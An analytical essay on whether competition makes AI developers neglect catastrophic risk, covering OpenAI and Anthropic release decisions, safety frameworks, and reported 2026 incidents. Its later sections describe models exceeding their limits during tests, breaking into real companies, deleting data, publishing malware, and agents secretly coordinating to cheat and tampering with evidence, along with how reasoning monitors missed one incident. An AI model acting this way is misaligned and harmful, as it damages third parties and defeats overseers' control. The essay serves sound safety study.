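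Sceptics can make their case even if the risk is above zero. Suppose that getting a new model sooner would bring the public 10 units of benefit, and that a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm. Rushing then benefits the public on balance if it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Someone who thinks it adds 0.01 points can reasonably welcome the race, while someone who thinks it adds a full point will expect ten times as much harm as benefit.

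But being fairly confident of no danger may not be enough. Someone who is 90% sure that rushing adds nothing, but sees a 10% chance that it adds 2 points, should expect it to add 0.2 points, twice the limit.

Sceptics can fairly object that this reasoning has no obvious stopping point. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, yet Häggström declines to condemn a release on that calculation alone, because philosophers still dispute how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses. He argues that developers should have to show before deployment that the risk is small. Sceptics would ask the people predicting an unprecedented catastrophe to prove their case first. Neither side has yet produced evidence that satisfies the other.

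## AI release decisions and safety commitments under competition

If competition leads developers to neglect tail risks, this should show in how they respond to safety concerns that arise before a planned release. Outsiders know the details of only a few such decisions. Three of OpenAI's are unusually well documented, partly because employees complained and the company published its own accounts. This doesn't show that OpenAI is more careless than its rivals, whose decisions are harder to examine.

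### One week to test GPT-4o

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. That December it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which set out the dangerous capabilities OpenAI would look for and how it would respond to them. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first major opportunity to apply the framework.

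OpenAI's testers had a week to test GPT-4o. In a July 2024 article reprinted by the Sun Journal, the Washington Post reported that some members of the company's safety team had felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet a launch date set by its leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. The employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, so they were objecting to the procedure rather than to a particular danger.

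OpenAI denied cutting corners. A member of its preparedness team said that a week had been enough for the tests, though he admitted that the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed and had arranged for human evaluators in several cities. In April it had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

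The fallback plan was a sensible precaution, because it would have let OpenAI respond to a bad result by accepting lower quality rather than delaying the launch. But it offered no protection against a danger the testers missed. Suppose testers would need three weeks on average to find a dangerous flaw, with the same chance of finding it on any day. They would find it within one week 28% of the time and within four weeks 74% of the time. If they initially estimated a 2% chance that the flaw existed, one week of testing without finding it should lower their estimate only to 1.4%, and four weeks should lower it to 0.5%.

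Some testing of GPT-4o continued after its launch. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report published that August, describes work from early March to late June by more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. OpenAI had held back some of the multimedia features at first, and the last phase of this testing concentrated on voice conversations, so the late testing is less damning than it would otherwise be.

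The hurried tests probably gave the right answer. OpenAI wrote in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe biological or cybersecurity risks, with or without safeguards. But a good outcome can make a poor procedure look adequate, as Dillon and Tinsley found when people rated managers after a near miss. OpenAI's staff seem to have resisted this error better than NASA's managers did. The preparedness team member recalled deciding "Let's not do it again", and the company promised more time for testing in future.

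William Saunders, who had resigned from the company in February, described a wider pattern of rushing safety work to meet release dates. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team studying the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### The update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic. The model flattered people, encouraged their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

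OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the cause. During one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with a set of reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely in future. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each beneficial-looking alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

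The company had several kinds of evidence before the release:

| Evidence | What it showed | Part in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results | Counted in favour |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update | Tipped the decision towards release |
| Impressions of expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | OpenAI considered them and went ahead |
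| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly covered direct harm by malicious users | Did not address this fault |
| Tests for sycophancy | None in the release process | None |

OpenAI had to choose between good measurements and the testers' unease. It chose the measurements, and later called this "the wrong call".

The measurements were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the update and to judge reactions in the user trial. A model that had learned to win approval would do well in a test of approval. The expert testers offered a more independent check, but they had only an impression to weigh against several sets of numbers.

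Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had a section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore identified the fault but had not tested for it.

OpenAI acted quickly once the fault was public. By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to let problems such as deception block future releases, even when user trials looked good and the evidence against release was only qualitative.

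OpenAI's account doesn't mention a rival or a deadline, so the episode is poor evidence that racing causes neglect. Mistaken belief explains it better. The company asked whether vague unease was a strong enough reason to stop a release. It could instead have asked whether its tests were good enough to justify releasing. For a catastrophic risk, which question a company asks could matter more than any single test.

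### The delay to Astra

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026. On 7 August, it disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. In the weeks before the disclosure, a different unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

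OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also stopped any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new automated monitoring that needed roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

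On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026) and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. It had adapted a test from the Hugging Face incident, giving models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In a test of tricks for getting forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

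A refusal rate of 91.5% offers less protection against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore relied on further safeguards, including automated filters and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts. It also limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

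These precautions took up research time at OpenAI and made the product less convenient. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. But the delay was short. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, and by the next day the Japanese outlet ITmedia NEWS (2026) was reporting that some organisations had access.

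OpenAI also appears to have done less than its written rule required. The 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Instead, it paused some work and continued smaller-scale training under tighter controls. On 1 September, it publicly set out what safeguards for a Critical model had to achieve, in the same post in which it declared Astra's safeguards adequate.

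OpenAI may have settled the standard internally much earlier. But in 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. OpenAI wrote the rule, decided when it applied and judged its own compliance, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company followed it.

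Astra is still the best evidence among these cases that a developer will accept a delay because of a tail risk. It is weaker evidence of what developers do when they have had no warning, because OpenAI had just seen one of its models break into another company.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have also stated what they may do if a competitor is less careful. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if another company releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires of itself. It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim.

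OpenAI justifies the clause on the grounds that its safeguards achieve less once a rival has released a model that poses the same danger. The strength of this argument depends on the danger. Suppose that the rival's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that loosening OpenAI's safeguards would raise its model's chance from 0.5% to 1.5%. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon can use the rival's model, so loosening OpenAI's safeguards may add almost no risk. But if the danger is that a model acts destructively on its own, each model is a separate source of risk. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes a catastrophe rises from about 2.5% to 3.5%. The clause is therefore much easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control, yet OpenAI applies the same conditions to both.

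If the rival loosens its safeguards again, OpenAI could loosen its own again and still keep its promise to stay more protective than the rival. This resembles Polborn's model, in which the most reckless developer sets the level for everyone. The real barrier to further loosening is the requirement not to increase overall risk, and OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met that requirement.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it rarely states how certain OpenAI must be that a safeguard works. A company with no fixed standard of certainty could relax its safeguards without using the competitor clause.

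OpenAI defended its release of Astra by pointing to its own safeguards rather than the clause. In May 2026 it had published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European law. In that document, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless further measures reduce the risk enough, with no exception based on what rivals do. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, so this commitment has more force than a voluntary promise. However, OpenAI (2026) announced at the same time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

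Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". In a footnote, the company said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, but that it would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act.

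Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause. Semafor quoted an executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.4 (2026) keeps the new separation between what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

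Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most clearly from its own plans for AI that could help a well-funded team develop a new biological or chemical weapon. It recommends that developers make a strong case that even such teams could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. For simpler weapons, it expects to meet its industry recommendation continuously.

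Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is the argument for staying in front, and it has the same weakness, since Anthropic's presence also speeds up the race. Anthropic also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before being forced to choose between pausing and falling behind.

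Critics objected that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional. They argued that revising a promise because of new evidence is quite different from making it depend on competitors. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, is more sympathetic. GovAI prefers a company to be honest about the limits on what it can do alone, but fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

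The new policy also commits Anthropic to the stricter industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too, which works in the opposite direction from OpenAI's clause. If the race is a stag hunt, such promises could help everyone slow down. But someone has to check compliance, and if every developer waits to be confident about the others, none is obliged to go first. Anthropic suggests that the best solution is for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

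Before Anthropic changed its policy, Google DeepMind had warned in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that it might adopt its own protocols only if other developers adopted similar ones. Semafor reported in 2026 that the heads of both companies had suggested that no single developer could slow down without help from regulators.

These clauses are better evidence of competitive pressure than any of the three release decisions, because the companies cite competition as the reason for them. The clauses do not show that any company has released a dangerous model it would otherwise have held back.

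### Faults that customers notice

Users could see ChatGPT's sycophancy and complained about it, and OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix it within days. Trout distinguishes such product accidents from accidents that harm people who never bought the product, and argues that market forces add useful discipline in the first case but far too little in the second when the harm is catastrophic.

Customers may even favour weaker safeguards. Someone who uses Astra for ordinary programming gains little from a filter that stops a stranger attacking a power station, but loses time whenever it wrongly interrupts their work. A rival with fewer interruptions would look like a better product until an attack happened. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the 2025 update is therefore weak evidence of how well it manages tail risks. Restoring an older model would also do little good after a catastrophe.

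The publicly known release decisions are not a fair sample. Disappointed employees tell reporters about rushed releases, whereas a three-week delay for more testing may never become news. If the public heard about 60% of rushed releases but only 10% of delayed ones, five rushed releases and ten delayed ones would produce about three stories of haste and one of restraint. Rushed releases would then seem more common than delayed ones, although they were only half as common.

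The bias can also make developers look more careful than they are. They have good reason to publicise their own restraint, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did when it announced a training delay in November 2026. Employees who see bad decisions may be unable to speak about them. In June 2024 several current and former OpenAI employees signed a letter asking AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public. Whatever the direction of the bias, a few well-known decisions can't show how often developers neglect a tail risk.

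These cases show how much depends on the developer's own judgment. In each one, OpenAI chose the tests, interpreted the results and set the release date. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told the Washington Post that outsiders had "no meaningful assurances" that companies were faithfully following their internal policies.

### A stop imposed from outside

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department overrode Anthropic's judgment and forced it to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order in June had called for a voluntary scheme to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement.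 *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) nevertheless described the result as licensing in practice.

The withdrawal shows that a government can stop a deployment even when the developer wants to continue. Anthropic had not necessarily neglected a risk, since a regulator can be mistaken or overcautious. Stopping one company also does not remove the pressure to race. For nearly three weeks, Anthropic's competitors could keep selling their best models while Anthropic could not. A rule that made every developer meet the same standard before release would avoid that problem.

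## AI models that entered real systems during tests, and the slowdowns that followed

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. Nobody was injured, so the companies could have treated the break-ins as harmless, as NASA's managers treated the damaged seals before the Challenger disaster. Anthropic and OpenAI instead brought in outside investigators and slowed some of their work. Critics doubt that the slowdowns were large enough to matter.

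### Anthropic's four break-ins

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four break-ins by versions of Claude, its AI model. Each began as a test of hacking ability, built by an outside company called Irregular, in which Claude had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The models also ran without the safeguards that released versions have, as is normal for this kind of test.

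| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abandon its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Broke into accounts unrelated to the exercise, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |

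Anthropic found three of these incidents by searching 141,006 test runs, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed the January break-in by Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

TechSpot reports that the first three incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500 of those searched. Someone who read 1,000 of the searched runs at random would have had a 96% chance of seeing none of the six. The search covered runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the real internet, whether or not it did, so the rate doesn't show how often Claude misbehaves once it gets there.

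In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault. It identified biased reasoning, meaning the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, meaning they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

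Anthropic had tested its first explanation by rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same computer output without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

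A fifth incident also suggests that the set-up alone was not to blame. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

### The attack on Hugging Face

*Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) summarises what investigators found about the OpenAI incident, in which many models worked together. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own. Some of the tasks had no legitimate solution. Since May, agents had been using part of OpenAI's systems as an unauthorised message board. In July, 1,196 of the agents found it, and more than 700 used it to discuss cheating.

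Between 8 and 20 July, agents broke out of OpenAI's systems and into those of Hugging Face and other organisations. They also tampered with evidence of their actions. Leech and Fraser say that OpenAI repeatedly failed to notice or respond over two months, even though the agents were communicating on its systems in something close to English.

One of the two reports, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came from two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Anthropic found no such coordination or concealment in its own four incidents, each of which involved a single copy of Claude attempting its assigned exercise. Both companies' models nevertheless did serious harm while trying to get a test result. OpenAI later built the same incentive to cause harm into its release tests for Astra.

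CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Disclosures from four companies make it difficult to dismiss the problem as one company's carelessness. Although they all came in one summer, they don't prove that models had suddenly become more dangerous, since Anthropic's oldest case dated from January and companies find more incidents when they look for them.

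### How much depended on luck

AI developers can rerun a model from the same point to see how else a near miss might have ended, which accident investigators can rarely do. Anthropic did this with the internal research model that had stopped its attack when it discovered that the systems were real. In most reruns, the model continued the attack. Someone who saw only the original run might have taken it as evidence that the model would behave well in an emergency.

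Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the 30% figure because, in its simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after saying, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. However, Mythos 5 had also said that the real internet was simulated.

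Anthropic then checked whether its monitoring would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a set of monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, the one that worried the company most, because they relied on the model's mistaken conclusion that nothing was real.

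Anthropic has since added tests for these faults, secured its test systems and set stricter requirements for outside partners. One of the new tests draws on the attack on Hugging Face, so within two months Anthropic was testing for a rival's failure. Near-miss reporting should let companies learn from each other in this way, which did not happen before the 1974 TWA crash.

Anthropic thinks Claude is unlikely to break into real systems in ordinary use, when nobody is telling it to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are running. This is more reassuring about customers' use than about the company's own tests, where all four break-ins began. Waiting longer before releasing a model to the public would not have prevented any of them.

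### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assessed the danger from misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low, arguing that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or severe undetected misalignment, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

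That October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

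Safety that rests on limited capabilities will not last if the capabilities keep growing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would try to cause a catastrophe, a 1% chance that it would be able to, and a 50% chance that safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.05%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being able to do it and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 2.5%. To bring it back to 0.05%, the developer would have to reduce the risk fifty-fold through better alignment and safeguards combined.

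The October review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Competition can therefore limit what the public learns about a risk even when a company lets outsiders examine it.

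Alongside that assessment, METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Better access cannot make up for weak measurement methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model may also do well on alignment tests simply because training taught it to pass them. Cotra, who helped METR investigate the OpenAI incident, worries that people are discussing how to audit companies' safety claims before the companies have made claims precise enough to check.

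### Amodei's call to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The employees wrote that each company faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei accepted that it had done little economic damage, but argued that equally misaligned and more capable agents could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet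 with a lasting network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

Amodei treated a small loss as evidence about a much larger one, which NASA's managers had failed to do. He did not think the same policy would have made sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He argued that an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk.

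His plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. According to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay, Demis Hassabis endorsed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

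Anthropic went further on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. He also announced several voluntary measures:

- Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January.
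- It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards work, including several of its most senior capability researchers.

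*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some launches were delayed as a result, and that Anthropic had already fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay, so Anthropic cannot claim it as a direct response to a near miss. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that the next models required better alignment and security "than we had at that time". Anthropic admitted this shortfall before a disaster and delayed its own product because of it, so it was not ignoring the risk.

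### How much time the delays buy

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used, puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

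The two views are easier to reconcile if the delay holds back a product more than it holds back research. Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments until January, with help from their existing models. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such an obvious deception.

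Lifland expects more from the waiting period between training a model and using it to improve its successors:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI matches the best human AI researchers | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, as Amodei recommends for the law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

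These medians are uncertain. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous.

A repeated wait can have more effect than a single delay because it interrupts the process by which each model speeds up work on the next. It also adds proportionally more to the time needed to produce each generation as that time gets shorter. A 14-day wait adds about 12% to a four-month development cycle, but nearly half to a one-month cycle if better AI makes development that fast.

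Anthropic chose a much shorter wait than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends for everyone. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. Amodei says the wait may grow longer.

Anthropic intended the six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities, but also to give itself time to protect the next model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. If the company used those weeks to fix a serious weakness, the delay could be worthwhile even if it did not postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

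### A limit for every developer

On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them over time. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a standard metric for how well a model predicts text, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

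Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the words that actually came next. If a model gives the right word a probability of one-quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, and if that probability rises to one-half, its perplexity falls to 2, so lower scores mean better predictions. The measure is precise and takes little compute, which would help developers check whether their rivals were keeping an agreement.

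Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He added that using it as a measure would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at difficult tasks without making it better at predicting text.

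That last objection is especially serious after the summer's incidents. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning afterwards to improve safety. A limit on perplexity alone could encourage them to expand that same stage of training.

Developers may agree that a limit is needed even if they disagree about the measure. Kaplan's reply was constructive, and publishing the figures let OpenAI compare them with its own. But the proposal doesn't require either company to slow down until they agree on a measure. Fudenberg and Koh's model also suggests that an agreement will be fragile if developers can hide their newest capabilities.

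### Whether the companies heeded the warnings

The case that the companies took these incidents seriously rests mainly on how they investigated them. Anthropic replaced a reassuring explanation with a more worrying one, published evidence that its monitoring could fail, and gave METR access to its staff and records. OpenAI also let outsiders investigate, and it paused some of its training in August. Amodei used another company's near miss to argue for changes at his own. These responses were less complacent than Dillon and Tinsley's experiments would lead one to expect.

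Critics who consider the response too small point to the pace of development. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China, and that developers should pause AI research as soon as possible while governments seek that agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals both to adopt its safety practices, which he considers "woefully inadequate", and to race towards superintelligence. The day before Amodei's second essay was published, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in Gemini's abilities.

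Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself, noting that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay Anthropic's share offering. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors have the threat of government penalties behind them. METR can report its findings, subject to any redactions, but cannot order Anthropic to stop.

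The companies took the incidents seriously as evidence about their models and made real changes to their tests and security, but there is little sign that this altered the race. Anthropic's measures are voluntary, and its strictest limit on self-improvement lasts two weeks. In Gan's model, a lone developer that slowed to the pace best for all developers achieved about a quarter of the benefit of a common rule, but Anthropic has slowed far less than that.

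What Anthropic does in January will be some evidence of whether it truly raised its standards or mainly chose a convenient date. Suppose a developer that had raised its standards would need to extend the delay 40% of the time, while one that had mainly chosen a convenient date would extend it 5% of the time. Someone who began evenly split between the two explanations should become 89% confident that Anthropic had raised its standards if it extends the delay. If training starts on time, that confidence should fall only from 50% to 39%. An on-time start would be more reassuring if Anthropic published the standard it had set and METR confirmed that the company had met it.

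If the waiting period grew longer over the following year and other developers adopted it too, that would suggest the warnings had changed the race. So would a review in which METR judged the risk low because of safeguards and alignment, even though the models had become capable of great harm. The most convincing evidence would be a developer holding back a valuable model because of a worrying test result, before a public incident forced it to explain itself.

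It would be a bad sign if Anthropic shortened or dropped the wait when a rival took the lead, or if developers trained much more capable models while METR was still finding the same weaknesses in their monitoring. It would also be a bad sign if developers gradually came to accept harmful behaviour in tests. If a 30% rate became normal for new models, and developers kept releasing such models because nothing terrible had happened, they would be repeating NASA's mistake with the O-rings.

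## What investors and insurers charge for the risk of an AI catastrophe

Investors and insurers could make frontier developers more careful without any new law. If a reckless company had to sell its shares for less or pay more for insurance, taking care would save it money. Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 is the best test of whether this happens, because the company had to describe its dangers in writing before anyone could buy.

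### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus, which describes its business and the main ways investors could lose money. Anthropic filed the first public version of its prospectus on 26 October. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company feared that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also admitted that its safeguards were incomplete and that people had sometimes got around them.

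Other warnings concern Anthropic's growing reliance on its own models, which now write much of its code and do some of its safety research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic as saying that misaligned models could undermine that work. Anthropic added that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result" of models getting better at hiding their objectives. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, notes Anthropic's admission that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress until after it had happened.

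The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is exceptionally long. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum computing firm Quantinuum, the next longest among the technology companies compared, and 15,600 for Meta. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, while SpaceX's fills 38 of more than 250.

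The length of a risk disclosure is weak evidence of candour, though, because shareholders can sue a company for leaving out an important risk, while adding another warning does it almost no harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, and thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. None of the warnings quoted above includes a probability, although Amodei has publicly estimated the risk at 10–25%.

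### Who could make Anthropic slow down

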